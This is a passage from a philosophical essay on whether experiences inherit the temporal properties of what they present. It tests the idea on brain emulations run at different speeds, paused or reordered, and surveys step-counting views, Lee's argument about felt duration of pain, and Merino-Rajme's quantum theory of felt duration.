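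This is hard to accept, though it isn't a contradiction. Mogensen gives a reason not to dismiss the idea too quickly. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is defined by the sequence of states it goes through, and nothing in the model corresponds to how long it spends in each. Mogensen thinks we should conclude that the model leaves something out, since experience takes place in time, rather than that time can make no difference to a computed mind. Mogensen also mentions Phillips's principle as a view on which the timing of an experience helps determine what it presents.

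The principle itself requires only that an experience last as long as what it presents. But Phillips explains this match by the events people perceive, and his explanation could lead to the same result here. If the simulated tone really lasts 2 milliseconds, then an emulation that perceives it correctly would have a 2-millisecond experience of a 2-millisecond tone. It is debatable whether the tone really lasts 2 milliseconds, since it lasts two seconds by the simulated clock.

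Content externalism, the view that what people think about depends partly on their surroundings, might also seem to support making content depend on speed. Mandik's *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown* (2010) applies the view to time with the example of Slow Earth, a planet where nearly everything takes a hundred times as long as it does here. An externalist would naturally say that the inhabitants mean something different by "hour", because their hours are longer. Similarly, an emulation that has always lived at *k* = 1,000 might mean by "two seconds" what we mean by "2 milliseconds". Its report that the tone lasted two seconds would then be correct.

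But externalists usually think that the content of someone's thoughts changes only slowly when they move to new surroundings. An emulation that had only just been sped up would still mean our seconds, and its 2-millisecond experience would still present a two-second tone. Mandik asks whether a change that takes a year on a planet running at the normal speed would take one year on Slow Earth or a hundred. For an emulation at *k* = 1,000, the change would take either one clock year, in which it lives through a thousand years, or less than nine hours of clock time, in which it lives through one. Mandik argues that an externalist who lets the change slow down along with everything else gives a contradictory account of what thoughts about time depend on.

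Even if externalists can solve this puzzle, they will have explained only what the emulation's thoughts and words are about. The tone may still sound the same to the emulation, just as a table looks no wider or narrower when we switch from inches to centimetres.

### Giving up seconds

It is much easier to give up claim 2. The fast emulation then has a 2-millisecond experience that presents a two-second tone. Retentional theorists and atomists already believe that experiences can be shorter than what they present. We would have to reject Foster's exact match between the two durations, but we could still keep order inheritance and relative inheritance.

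The case against this rests on an intuition. Phillips asks readers to imagine hearing a singer hold a long note, and then to say how long their experience of it lasted. The natural answer is that it lasted as long as the note seemed to. Emulations would also give this answer, whatever their speed, because the machine computes the same reply. If claims 3 and 4 are true, and an experience presents durations in seconds, the emulations would be wrong at nearly every speed. So we can't infer from finding the answer natural that we are running at the one speed where it's right.

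Phillips would reject claim 1, since he thinks experience presents durations only in relation to each other. On his view, the emulation never hears the tone as lasting two seconds, even at *k* = 1, so absolute inheritance does not apply. The emulation judges the tone's length in seconds from memory, and its memories are the same at every speed.

Lee mentions, without adopting it, the similar possibility that we experience the duration of outside events relative to the rate of processes inside the brain, such as those that keep track of time. If so, the fast and the slow emulation can have the same experience of the tone, and both can be correct. The tone and the emulation's internal clock speed up together, so the clock counts the same number of cycles during the tone at either speed.

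Rejecting claim 1 or claim 2 seems far more reasonable than believing that an experience can outlast the machine, or that an emulation can hear a half-hour tone and find it short. Rejecting either claim means giving up the idea that experiences inherit lengths in seconds. A defender of inheritance can still hold that experiences inherit the order of the events they present and the ratios between their lengths.

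Running an emulation at any constant speed preserves the order and relative durations of its experiences. Something that happens *t* simulated seconds into the run happens *t*/*k* clock seconds into it. Dividing every time by the same positive number can't change which of two events comes first, or how many times longer one is than the other. If a one-second tone follows the two-second tone, the experiences of them might take 2 milliseconds and 1 millisecond, or about 33 minutes and 17 minutes, but the first always comes before the second and takes twice as long. In the formula for relative inheritance, *x* = *c* × *p*, changing the speed only changes *c*. If *c* is 1 in an ordinary brain, it is 1/*k* in the emulation.

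Order inheritance and relative inheritance therefore predict no difference between emulations that run at different constant speeds, so if they are true at *k* = 1, they are also true at *k* = 1,000. If Lee is right that they are false of human beings, they are false of a faithful emulation at any speed.

### When the speed changes during a run

Real computers rarely keep to one speed, because they have other jobs to do. Suppose the emulation hears two simulated tones, one after the other, each lasting one simulated second, and they seem equally long. The machine computes the first at *k* = 1 and the second at *k* = 4, so the first takes 1 second of clock time and the second 0.25 seconds. By claim 3, the change of speed makes no difference to how the tones seem, so they still seem equally long. But by claim 4, the experience of the first tone lasts four times as long as the experience of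 the second, so relative inheritance is false.

Phillips can't reply that experience doesn't present seconds, because this case requires only that the two tones seem equally long, and he agrees that people can hear tones that way. A change of speed therefore raises a problem for relative inheritance, just as a different constant speed does for absolute inheritance.

The change of speed also affects rhythm. Suppose a simulated metronome ticks five times at intervals of half a simulated second, and the machine switches from *k* = 1 to *k* = 4 at the third tick. The emulation hears an even beat, but the intervals between its experiences of the ticks are 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125 seconds. Helmholtz's claim that perceptions copy the regular return of events is false of this emulation, although it still experiences the ticks in the right order.

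Phillips has one more resource, which is to compare each tone with the thoughts that accompany it. Suppose the emulation has two thoughts in each simulated second. While it hears the first tone, its thoughts last 0.5 seconds each by the clock, and while it hears the second they last 0.125 seconds each. In both cases the experience of the tone lasts as long as two thoughts. If the emulation experiences each tone only as two thoughts long, relative inheritance holds for both. (This is unlike the climber's fall, in which thoughts speed up and hearing doesn't. Here both speed up together, so the second tone doesn't seem drawn out.)

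But this works only if the emulation never experiences the tones in relation to each other. If it hears them as equally long, relative inheritance requires its experiences of them to be equally long, and they aren't. The same problem arises if a thought during the first tone seems to last as long as a thought during the second, because the experience then presents a 0.5-second thought and a 0.125-second thought as equal.

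Measuring the two experiences by the number of thoughts they contain, instead of by the clock, would make them equally long, since each contains two. That would save relative inheritance in this case, but it would change what the principle means by the length of an experience, which was supposed to be comparable with the length of a tone.

**Weaker comparisons.** Phillips leaves open whether we perceive how many times longer one event is than another, or only which is longer. If we perceive only which is longer, relative inheritance is easier to satisfy. Suppose a two-second tone follows a one-second tone, and the machine runs at *k* = 1 for the short one and at *k* = 1.5 for the long one. The experiences last 1 second and about 1.33 seconds. The ratio is wrong, but the tone that seems longer still has the longer experience. If the machine runs at *k* = 4 for the long tone, that experience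 lasts half a second, and even the weaker version of relative inheritance fails. When two tones seem exactly equal, any change of speed between them makes their experiences differ in length.

Phillips also leaves open how far apart two events can be for us to still perceive their relative lengths. This matters for an emulation that runs at *k* = 1 in the morning and *k* = 4 in the afternoon. If experience compares only events that are close together, the emulation can never hear a morning tone and an afternoon tone as equal, though it may judge them equal from memory. Relative inheritance then fails only around the change of speed. But if experience also compares each new tone with a stored standard, such as the average length of recent sounds, the failure would last until the standard included nothing from before the change.

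### Pauses and shuffled segments

A machine can also stop completely. Suppose it plays the two-second tone at *k* = 1, halts after one second, and resumes an hour later from the same state. The emulation hears a single unbroken tone. The run takes 3,602 seconds, including the halt.

It isn't obvious what happens to the emulation's experience during that hour. The machine still holds the state it was in when it stopped. Mogensen discusses evidence that the contents of human experience may change in jumps, and points out that people needn't lose consciousness between them. Experience could "sample and hold", like a liquid crystal display, which shows the same picture until it refreshes. If the emulation's experience holds in the same way, it lasts for 3,602 seconds while presenting a tone of only two seconds. Absolute inheritance then fails, and so does relative inheritance if another tone,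 heard without a pause, seems just as long.

It seems more likely that experience stops when the computation does, because a stored state does nothing. If so, only two seconds of the run contain experience, as absolute inheritance requires. But the tone seems unbroken to the emulation, and being unbroken is a temporal property. Phillips's principle covers every temporal property that experience presents, so an experience of an unbroken tone shouldn't have an hour missing from the middle. Mogensen considers the idea that an experience of something continuous needn't be continuous, just as an experience of something red needn't be red. Defenders of inheritance can't say this, because their view depends on time differing from colour in this respect. They could reply that the emulation fails to hear a gap without hearing the tone as continuous, but this is hard to believe of a steady tone.

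Digital computers also work in separate steps, so on a small enough scale every run is full of pauses. We wouldn't normally say that a process stops between its steps, any more than a party stops whenever all the guests stand still for a moment. A pause of an hour seems clearly too long to ignore, but there is no obvious length at which a pause begins to count.

None of these changes affects the order of the emulation's experiences. To change the order, the machine would have to compute parts of the run out of sequence, which isn't easy because it normally needs the result of each step to compute the next. But suppose it has already simulated tone A followed by tone B, and saved the emulation's state at the moment B began. It can then run the same steps again in a different order, loading the saved state to compute B first and then going back to the beginning to compute A.

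While the machine computes B, the emulation seems to remember having just heard A, and it would say that B came second. If this second run contains an experience of A followed by B, and each tone's part of the experience happens when the machine computes that tone, order inheritance is false.

This conclusion doesn't follow from claim 3 alone, because claim 3 is only about speed. It also requires that what an experience presents doesn't depend on the order in which the machine carries out the steps, and extensionalists have good reason to deny that. In the second run, hearing A has no effect on hearing B, because the machine took the starting state for B from the earlier run. The two hearings are not successive parts of one experience. So extensionalists can say that the second run contains an experience of B and an experience of A, but no experience of A followed by B. They must then accept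 that the emulation, while hearing B, is convinced that it has just heard A, much like James's newly created man.

A retentional theorist would say instead that the emulation's state during B can by itself present A as just past. The second run would then contain an experience of A followed by B, and that experience would occur before the machine had computed A. Retentional theorists already reject order inheritance, so they can accept this result. Shuffling the steps therefore doesn't give an independent argument against order inheritance, whereas changing the speed threatens relative inheritance even on an extensional view.

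### Watching the outside world

The simulated tone sped up and slowed down with the emulation, but a real mug takes the same time to fall at any emulation speed. Suppose Bostrom and Yudkowsky's upload, running at *k* = 1,000, watches through a camera as a mug falls about 1.2 metres in half a second. The fall and the upload's experience of it both last half a second by the clock. In that time the machine computes 500 seconds of the upload's life, or a little over eight minutes. The only open question is how long the fall seems to the upload to last.

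If the fall seems to last half a second, absolute inheritance is true in this case and the upload sees the fall correctly. If it seems to last 500 seconds, absolute inheritance is false. Claim 3 favours the second answer, because the upload processes the same images, in the same sequence, as an emulation at *k* = 1 watching a mug take 500 seconds to fall. The match between the fall and the experience doesn't support the inheritance principle either way, since the principle concerns only how long the fall seems to last.

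For Phillips, this case resembles the climber's fall. If the upload has two thoughts in each simulated second, it has a thousand thoughts while the mug falls. The fall can seem a thousand thoughts long, and the experience of it lasts that long, so relative inheritance holds. The upload may then judge that the mug took eight minutes to fall. But if it knows how fast it is running, it can work out that the mug took half a second, even though the fall looked extremely slow.

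It is doubtful, though, that the upload has a single experience of the whole fall. If one experience covers about half a second of a person's life, one of the upload's experiences covers half a millisecond on the clock, or a thousandth of the fall. In the first ten simulated seconds the mug drops by only about half a millimetre, so at first it would probably look as still as an hour hand. Even just before it hits the floor, it moves about 5 millimetres per simulated second. The upload sees short stretches of this slow movement and has to rely on memory to judge how long the fall took altogether. (It would also need a special camera. An ordinary one that takes 60 pictures a second would show the upload a new picture only about every 17 simulated seconds.)

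A smaller speed-up avoids this problem. Suppose a light comes on for a tenth of a second and an emulation watches it at *k* = 4. The emulation processes the light as it would a 0.4-second light at ordinary speed, which is short enough to fit into a single experience. By the clock, the experience lasts 0.1 seconds. If the light seems to last 0.4 seconds, absolute inheritance is false, but if experience presents only ratios, the case doesn't conflict with the principle. If the emulation instead watched a recording played four times too fast, the case would match that of the simulated tone, because the events would speed up along with the emulation.

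A slow emulation would not see the mug fall. At *k* = 1/1,000, the half-second fall would take up half a millisecond of simulated time, so the mug would seem to be in someone's hand and then on the floor. The emulation would have no experience of the fall, so the inheritance principle would not apply. Each simulated second would take nearly 17 minutes by our clocks, so the second hand of a wall clock would go round more than 16 times in that second and look like a blur. The hour hand would turn about 8 degrees, which is a little faster than a second hand looks to us, so the emulation could see it move.

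The table assumes that claims 3 and 4 are true, and that all three versions of the principle hold for an emulation running steadily at *k* = 1. The last column applies only if experience presents durations in seconds.

| Case | Order inheritance | Relative inheritance | Absolute inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-second tone at *k* = 1,000 | holds | holds | fails: the experience lasts 2 ms |
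| The same tone at *k* = 1/1,000 | holds | holds | fails: the experience lasts 33 minutes |
| Two simulated tones that seem equal, the first at *k* = 1 and the second at *k* = 4 | holds | fails by the clock; holds if experience compares each tone only with the thoughts during it | fails for the second tone |
| One-hour pause halfway through a tone at *k* = 1 | holds | fails if experience continues during the pause and an uninterrupted tone seems equally long | fails if experience continues during the pause; otherwise holds if the gap doesn't count |
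| Tone B computed before tone A, both at *k* = 1 | fails if the run contains an experience of A followed by B | holds | holds |
| Real mug that falls for half a second, watched at *k* = 1,000 | holds | holds | holds if the fall seems to last half a second; fails if it seems to last 500 seconds |

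## Whether counting steps requires giving up the principle (2011–2017)

An emulation that hears a simulated two-second tone runs through the same steps whether the machine takes 2 milliseconds or half an hour. On the step-indexed view, it lives through two seconds either way. Utilitarians defended something like this view online soon after Bostrom and Yudkowsky's paper came out. In *Sentience and clock speed*, posted on the forum Felicifia, Tomasik (2011) discussed their upload example and argued that time matters only because of what a brain can do in it, and a slower brain does less in an hour.

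In March 2012 Pablo Stafforini replied that only the computation should matter to hedonistic utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and pain. He argued that running the same program on a faster computer changes the "density of experience" but not the quantity of pain. Tomasik agreed, writing that if a happiness algorithm takes 20 steps, running them matters equally however fast the machine is.

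Both remarks are about how much pleasure or pain there is. Stafforini thought that changing the speed *would* change the subjective duration of an experience, though he didn't explain what he meant. So someone can measure pain by steps without measuring time by steps. The step-indexed view is the further claim that the time a mind lives through also stays the same when the speed changes.

Another contributor, DanielLC, supported this claim by arguing from relativity that a total in "objective" time would depend on who was measuring, while a total in subjective time would not. But the time on a clock travelling with each mind is also the same for all observers, so this is no reason to count steps instead.

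It is also unclear what counts as a step. DanielLC thought that a brain with twice as many neurons, firing just as often, would produce twice as much utility. Tomasik thought that the extra computation would count only if it added to conscious feelings. In 2013 he considered using neurons' firing rate as a clock speed for animals. In one theoretical model, neurons fired an average of 6.18 times a second in mice and 1.68 in humans, so weighting experiences by firing rate would give a mouse 3.7 times the weight of a human. He doubted that firing rate was a good guide to the speed of experience.

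For emulations of a single brain, we can avoid this problem by counting how many seconds of that brain's activity the steps reproduce. But this doesn't tell us whether a second of a mouse's brain activity is as long for the mouse as a second of yours is for you.

Someone who counts steps may seem to reject the inheritance principle, since they think a mind can live through two seconds in 2 milliseconds. We need to ask whether they must reject it, and whether rejecting it would support counting steps, since the best-known case against the principle might undermine step-counting too.

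### What a step-counter has to reject

If experience presents durations in seconds, a step-counter has to reject absolute inheritance, because a fast emulation's experience of the two-second tone lasts far less than two seconds. The step-counter can still keep order and relative inheritance if the emulation runs at a steady speed. A step-counter who agrees with Phillips that experience never presents durations in seconds can keep absolute inheritance too.

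Relative inheritance does fail if the machine speeds up between two tones that seem equally long and we measure the experiences by the clock. But this follows from the assumption that speed makes no difference to how the tones seem, which people can accept without counting steps. Someone who does count steps can also keep relative inheritance in a natural way, by measuring experiences in steps instead. The two tones take the same number of steps, so the experiences of them are then equally long.

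This would be an odd way to measure most events, but Lee describes a view that would make sense of it. On this view, experience has a phenomenal metric, a measure that is part of what an experience is like. The metric belongs to whole stretches of experience and gives each stretch at least a rough length, which reflects how long it feels. Lee thinks Dainton holds this view or something close to it.

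The phenomenal metric fits well with the extensional model. Your experience of a melody is still spread over clock time, but it also has a second length, in phenomenal time, and one length can change without the other. Similarly, a reel of film has both a length in metres and a running time, and a faster projector shortens the running time but not the reel.

A step-counter can add that phenomenal length depends on the number of steps. The experience of the two-second tone then has a phenomenal length of two seconds at every speed. If the machine changes speed between two tones that seem equal, the experiences still have the same phenomenal length. If it halts for an hour in the middle of a tone, it runs no steps during that hour, so the halt adds nothing to the experience's phenomenal length. In these cases, a step-counter can accept order, relative and absolute inheritance if they measure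 experiences in phenomenal time.

The inheritance principle may seem trivial, because if the phenomenal length of an experience is just how long its object seems to last, the two must match. The principle is more interesting if we can measure phenomenal length in some other way, such as by counting steps, but then it might be false.

For example, suppose an emulation sees a series of pictures, each lasting half a simulated second, and the last one is an oddball that seems 12% longer than the rest. The machine runs the same number of steps during each picture. If the experience of each picture takes up all of those steps, the experience of the oddball is no longer than the others, and relative inheritance fails even when we count in steps. We could say that the experience of the oddball has a greater phenomenal length because the oddball seems longer, but that would make the match between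 the experience's length and the length it presents true by definition, and we would no longer be measuring phenomenal length in steps.

A supporter of the phenomenal metric could still make a substantive claim without mentioning steps, namely that a single measure applies to everything someone experiences at a given time, so anything that stretches part of the experience stretches all of it. As Lee points out, this predicts that a flickering picture will seem to flicker more slowly whenever it seems to last longer, and that isn't what Pariyadath and Eagleman found. The supporter could reply that each sense, or even each aspect of a sense, has its own measure. But then they have to say how many streams of experience in a mind can stretch separately, and it is hard to see what would settle that.

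Michael Pelczar separates the two kinds of duration even more sharply. According to Phillips, Pelczar argues that phenomenal duration no more requires real duration than phenomenal shape requires real shape. If that's right, time is like colour, and we have no reason to expect clock time and phenomenal time to match. But Pelczar also thinks we have no compelling reason to locate consciousness in time at all. A step-counter can't easily accept this, because they think an emulation's experiences happen when the machine runs the steps.

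### Quickly and Slowly

Lee thinks there is no phenomenal metric. To explain why, he compares two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second tone sounds to Slowly the way a two-second tone sounds to Quickly, and the same is true of every other duration and rate of change they can perceive. The names describe how the world seems to each person, so Slowly has the faster brain. Quickly is like an emulation watching the outside world at *k* = 1, and Slowly is like the same emulation at *k* = 2.

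Neither of them has to be misperceiving anything. Each perceives the world in their normal way, and it would be arbitrary to say that one is wrong about how long the tone lasts. So they don't seem to differ in how many seconds they take the tone to last. On the phenomenal metric view, their experiences differ because Slowly has twice as much phenomenal time in each second of clock time.

Lee's chapter *Making Sense of Subjective Time* (2017) is about whether two people could differ in this way without either being under an illusion. According to Phillips, who edited the book it appears in, Lee discusses the proposal that we experience durations relative to the rate of some process inside us. Slowly's internal process runs twice as fast, so more of it takes place during the tone. Lee finds serious difficulties with the proposal and concludes that the puzzle remains.

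Lee (2017), in *Explaining away temporal flow*, gives a short version of the problem. Suppose the brain keeps time with something like a sand clock, and a certain amount of sand falls while a tone plays. It seems unlikely that experience presents the tone's length in units of sand, even if we might say the brain represents it that way. If experience doesn't use such units, Lee thinks the best we can say is that the clock's state represents whatever duration normally causes it. This explains how the experience gets connected to a length of time in the world, but not what the experience is like or why it differs between Quickly and Slowly.

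In the same article, Lee accepts, as a step-counter would, that a mind's internal workings determine how durations feel to it. If your twin on Slow Earth has a brain that does everything yours does but more slowly, your twin's experiences of duration will be just like yours. But Lee doubts that this gives us a measure of subjective time. He is replying to the philosopher Simon Prosser, who measures subjective time in "A-seconds" and thinks that people with faster brains fit more of them into each physical second. Lee objects that a one-second tone and a two-second tone might affect the mind differently without anything about those effects making one twice as great as the other.

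This is a problem for step-counters too. They can count 20,000 steps in one run and 10,000 in another, but they still need a reason to think that the longer run *feels* twice as long, and not merely different.

### Five minutes of pain and fifteen

Suppose you have to choose between two painful hours. The pain will be equally intense in both, but your brain will run at twice its usual speed during one. Lee thinks common sense tells us to avoid the sped-up hour, because it will be just like two ordinary hours of pain. A phenomenal metric would justify this choice, since the sped-up hour would contain two hours of phenomenal time. The step-indexed view would justify it too. But Lee argues in his 2013 draft that the choice may rest on a mistake.

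Consider a pain that stays at the same intensity for 5 minutes, and another that stays at that intensity for 15. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If atomism is true, what a stretch of experience is like depends entirely on what it is like at each moment.
2. We can match each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 3*t* of the longer one. The end of the first minute goes with the end of the third, and so on, up to the end of the fifth minute and the end of the fifteenth.
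3. No moment of either pain is left over, and the pain feels the same at each pair of matching moments.
4. The length of an experience in clock time is not itself something we feel.
5. So the two pains don't differ in themselves in what they are like.

If time is continuous, both stretches of pain contain infinitely many moments, and multiplying the time since the start by three pairs each moment of the shorter one with exactly one moment of the longer. This supports the third step, which may seem surprising because the longer pain appears to contain more moments.

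In another version, Quickly and Slowly each have the same constant pain for 5 minutes by the clock. At each moment, Quickly's pain feels the same as Slowly's. Slowly may have more thoughts during the pain and may feel that it has gone on for longer. But Lee points out that these are facts about Slowly's other mental states, not about the pain itself.

He concludes that how long a pain feels is just how long it seems, on reflection, to have lasted. He calls this the retrospective view. Slowly's pain seems longer in this sense, and a 15-minute pain usually seems longer than a 5-minute one, but neither contains more felt time.

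An emulation that is in pain for 15 minutes at *k* = 1 runs three times as many steps as it would in 5 minutes, so step-counters will say that it lives through three times as much pain. But on Lee's view, the two pains are no different in what they are like in themselves, despite the extra steps. The same goes for an emulation that is in pain for 5 minutes at *k* = 3. Someone who rejects inheritance because they accept atomism may therefore lose the quantity they wanted to measure by counting steps.

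Someone might reject absolute inheritance only because a fast emulation's experiences are so short, and still believe that experiences have earlier and later parts. They haven't accepted atomism, so they don't have to accept Lee's conclusion.

### Resisting the match

A natural objection is that experiences take time, so we shouldn't match instants. Lee agrees that they take time but thinks this makes no difference. We can replace each instant with a millisecond-long experience centred on it. These experiences overlap, so they still form a continuous series, and we can still match the one at *t* with the one at 3*t*.

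Another response is that at each moment time seems to pass at a certain rate, and that this rate is faster for Quickly than for Slowly. Lee replies with an example about a film. To adapt it slightly, suppose Quickly watches a two-hour film while Slowly watches a version that someone has sped up to one hour. What Slowly experiences half an hour in could be exactly like what Quickly experiences after an hour, and so on throughout the film. Yet Slowly gets through the whole series of experiences in half the time. So two people can have the same experiences from moment to moment at different rates, and the rate isn't a further part of what each moment is like. (A step-counter should find this convincing, since it is what they believe about running an emulation at two speeds.)

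The first step of the argument is more open to question. Chuard (2020), in *Experiential holism in time*, uses "atomism" for the claim that shorter experiences completely determine the longer ones they make up. But on his account, what the whole is like depends on the relations between the shorter experiences as well as on what each is like on its own. The first and last moments are 15 minutes apart in the longer pain and 5 minutes apart in the shorter one. Matching the two pains moment by moment ignores this difference. Lee can reply that we don't feel distances in clock time, but then the argument depends on its fourth step as much as on atomism.

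Many philosophers also reject atomism, despite Lee's argument from trace integration. Phillips rejects it because he thinks stretches of experience lasting about half a second are more basic than their parts. Even if he is right, it doesn't obviously follow that a 15-minute pain has a felt length of its own. As Chuard notes, someone who thinks short experiences determine their parts can still hold that much longer stretches depend on the short ones. And if those half-second stretches overlap, we can match them just as Lee matches moments.

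### Could felt duration be a kind of density?

Perhaps a sped-up hour feels longer because more happens in it. In 2009 Eagleman and Pariyadath suggested that the felt duration of a stimulus reflects how much energy the brain spends on representing it. Lee takes them to mean that felt duration is identical to the energy spent. He also considers similar proposals about the flow of information. We could measure this flow by how improbable the scene is, how large a representation the brain needs for it, how finely the senses divide up time, or how many events could serve as cues to duration.

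Lee finds it plausible that the brain uses information flow to keep track of time, but not that felt duration consists in it. A creature with rich experiences but no internal clock would have a great deal of information flowing through its mind, yet nothing would ever seem to it to last a long or a short time. Another creature might keep time with special circuits that ignore how much information it takes in, and things would still seem to it to last. So information flow is neither sufficient nor necessary for a sense of duration.

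Closing your eyes also cuts off a lot of information, but it doesn't make time seem to speed up. Many of these measures apply only to perception, but a pain or a train of thought can also feel long.

Lee suspects the same is true of any other measure of how densely packed experience is, and steps seem to be a good example. Every program runs steps, including one that has experiences but no sense of time. If steps affect how long something feels, some part of the program must keep track of them, or of something that varies with them.

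This is a good objection to the claim that felt duration consists in steps. But a step-counter could say that subjective time isn't felt duration at all. Bostrom and Yudkowsky already distinguished it from a subject's estimate of how much time has passed, and they could also distinguish it from how long things feel. It would then measure how much a mind has lived through, whether or not the mind notices. This position is coherent, but it needs a new argument, because a step-counter who takes it can no longer say that we should avoid the sped-up hour of pain because it would feel like two hours.

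### The costs of the retrospective view

Lee admits that his own view is hard to accept. Suppose someone promises that after an hour of pain, before you have time to think about it, they will make the hour seem to have been very short. This hardly makes the hour more appealing. Lee compares the promise with an anaesthetic that is said to leave people in pain but stop them remembering it. Such a drug is disturbing because the pain still happens. The retrospective view seems to make a similar mistake by letting the amount of pain depend on what happens afterwards.

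There may also be no single answer to how long a pain seems to have lasted. Your impression might change a few minutes later, or the pain might be so disorienting that you have no impression at all. In either case, it seems there should still be a fact about how much pain there was.

Lee also asks what these impressions are about. If Quickly and Slowly are both right about their pains, the pains should differ in some way that makes them both right, and phenomenal length would be an obvious candidate. Lee replies that Quickly and Slowly also have different impressions of how long a tone lasts, and the tone can't have a phenomenal length because it isn't an experience. Those impressions must be about something else, such as how the tone's length compares with the rate of the processes they use to keep time. Their impressions of pain could likewise be about how the pain's length compares with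 that rate.

This reply may give step-counters some of what they want. In an emulation, the comparison would roughly amount to counting the internal clock's cycles during the pain. That count is the same at every speed and three times as high for a 15-minute pain as for a 5-minute one. But it depends on a clock that isn't part of the pain. If someone switched off only the clock, there would be no count, and the pain would presumably be just as bad.

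How long the pain seems afterwards is also the same at every speed, because every faithful run ends with the same memories. But it doesn't always correspond to the number of steps run. Someone could start an emulation with memories of a 15-minute pain it never had. The pain would seem to have lasted 15 minutes, although the machine had run none of the steps that would produce it.

Lee has no reply to the other two costs, and simply accepts them. He thinks that nothing we can observe in our own experience contradicts his view, and that the belief in a real difference between 5 minutes of pain and an hour of it is a natural theory about our experience. Hedonists would then have no straightforward way of adding up pleasure and pain, and neither would anyone else who thinks that the amount of pain matters. This is a lot to give up, and someone who is less sure of atomism than Lee could reasonably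 take it as a reason to reject atomism. (Mogensen later published a similar example, with pains of one and two seconds, and took it as obvious that the longer one is worse.)

### Merino-Rajme's quantum theory

Lee can match 5 minutes of pain with 15 only if experience is continuous. If it comes in separate half-second units, the shorter pain contains 600 of them and the longer one 1,800, so pairing them off leaves 1,200 unmatched. The longer pain would then contain more experience even if each unit felt the same.

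According to Mogensen, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed in the mid-nineteenth century that consciousness is a succession of separate frames, and that the rate at which they follow one another is our basic standard for measuring time. On this view, a creature with more frames per second lives through more subjective time.

Merino-Rajme (2014), in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, develops a modern version. She calls the units of felt duration quanta. A short event's felt duration is how much of a quantum it seems to take up, while a long event's depends on how many quanta it contains. In an interview with the university magazine Endeavors, she described quanta as "bursts" that are almost always the same size.

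Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, explains the theory with the example of a fun party. You have been there for over three hours, but it feels as though it has just started. Yet nobody seems to talk unusually fast, and a falling glass of wine doesn't seem to rush to the floor. The whole party feels short although its parts feel normal. Similarly, in a boring film, the characters talk at an ordinary speed but the whole film seems to go on for ever.

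You were conscious for most of the party, so unconsciousness can't explain why it felt short. Forgetting most of it can't explain this either, because you would have forgotten just as much of a duller party, which would have felt longer.

Merino-Rajme proposes that your mind works like a clock whose ticks are quanta. A quantum is a short stretch of experience that you take in as a single whole, such as the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. You hear the two sounds one after the other, but they belong together in a way that the sounds of a whole concert do not. A quantum counts towards felt duration only if you notice it as a unit. You notice fewer quanta than usual at the party because your attention is on your friends, and more during the boring film because your attention wanders.

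Suppose a quantum lasts half a second and you normally notice every one. A three-hour party contains 21,600 quanta. If you notice only a third of them, it seems to you that only 7,200 have passed, and the party feels as though it lasted an hour.

This case is a problem for relative inheritance if Merino-Rajme is right that you experience the party's length. The conversations seem to last as long as usual, but the party they make up seems too short. No series of experiences could match both apparent lengths, because the parts of a real three-hour stretch can't add up to one hour. Phillips might reply that you only judge the party's length from memory, and that experience itself never covers more than a short stretch. But Merino-Rajme thinks the party can still feel short after you have looked at your watch.

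Some of her later work makes the theory harder to apply. *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* (Merino-Rajme 2022) describes an hour-long train ride that feels like 20 minutes to someone absorbed in an hour-long song. Psychologists usually say that an absorbing task leaves less attention for keeping time, but listening to music involves paying close attention to time, so on their model the ride should feel longer. The quantum theory seems to face a similar problem, since someone listening closely to a song ought to notice how its sounds group into units. Merino-Rajme now proposes that absorption puts the song on a separate mental timeline, so that less time seems to pass on the main one. She doesn't claim that this explains every illusion of duration.

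### Steps and units of experience

Researchers disagree about whether experience has units at all. Mogensen describes some of the evidence that it does. People looking at a spinning disk in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films, which suggests that vision samples the scene at intervals. In a 2020 experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues, people watched a stream of vertical lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when there were three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two cancelled and the third stayed separate, although it was much closer to the second than the first was. This suggests that the brain processes what we see in windows of about 450 milliseconds and starts afresh after each. The psychologist Peter White has reviewed evidence of this kind and finds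 it unpersuasive.

Such units of experience, if they exist, are much longer than a computer's steps. If each step of an emulation updates every simulated neuron and covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, a unit lasting half a simulated second takes 5,000 steps. A processor cycle, a single tick of the computer's clock, is shorter still, because updating tens of billions of neurons takes an enormous number of cycles.

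So we can't assume that every step adds a little experience. A machine that stops after 2,500 steps has run half the steps needed for one unit, but it may not have produced half an experience, just as half of a doorbell's chime may not be heard as half of a "ding-dong". Likewise, if Tomasik's happiness algorithm needs all 20 steps to produce a moment of happiness, running ten of them might produce none.

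The number of steps also depends on how the program is written. If a programmer makes the updates twice as frequent, each unit of experience takes 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. Unless the extra precision changes what the simulated neurons do, the emulation will have the same experiences, and it would be absurd to say that it now lives twice as long. The step-indexed view avoids this if duration is measured in seconds of the original brain's activity, because each of those seconds also takes twice as many steps, but then the number of steps has little role in determining how long an experience lasts.

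The table uses made-up numbers to show how the measures give different results over one minute of the brain's activity.

| Run | Clock time | Steps | Units of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed (*k* = 1) | 60 s | 600,000 | 120 |
| *k* = 1,000 | 0.06 s | 600,000 | 120 |
| *k* = 1, with updates twice as frequent | 60 s | 1,200,000 | 120 |
| *k* = 1, with units that last 0.4 simulated seconds | 60 s | 600,000 | 150 |

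The last row may not be far-fetched. Some researchers link the length of the units to the alpha rhythm, electrical activity in the brain that repeats about 8 to 12 times a second. Mogensen reports that Giovanna Mioni and colleagues used weak electric currents to speed up or slow down this rhythm, and that this changed how long people judged a stimulus to last. If the rhythm sets the pace of experience, an emulation could have more units in a minute without running any faster. Even seconds of brain activity would then be the wrong thing to count for someone who thinks that units of experience are what matter.

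The quantum theory can also explain why a song sounds different when someone speeds it up. Merino-Rajme points out that if we experienced only how the parts of a song compare with each other, an hour-long song would sound the same as a version squeezed into 15 minutes. We must also be comparing the song with something that doesn't shrink with it. Counting quanta could provide that comparison, since with half-second quanta the full version contains 7,200 and the short one 1,800. If a machine instead speeds up both the song and the listener by a factor of four, the listener still has 7,200 quanta, and the song sounds the same as it did at normal speed.

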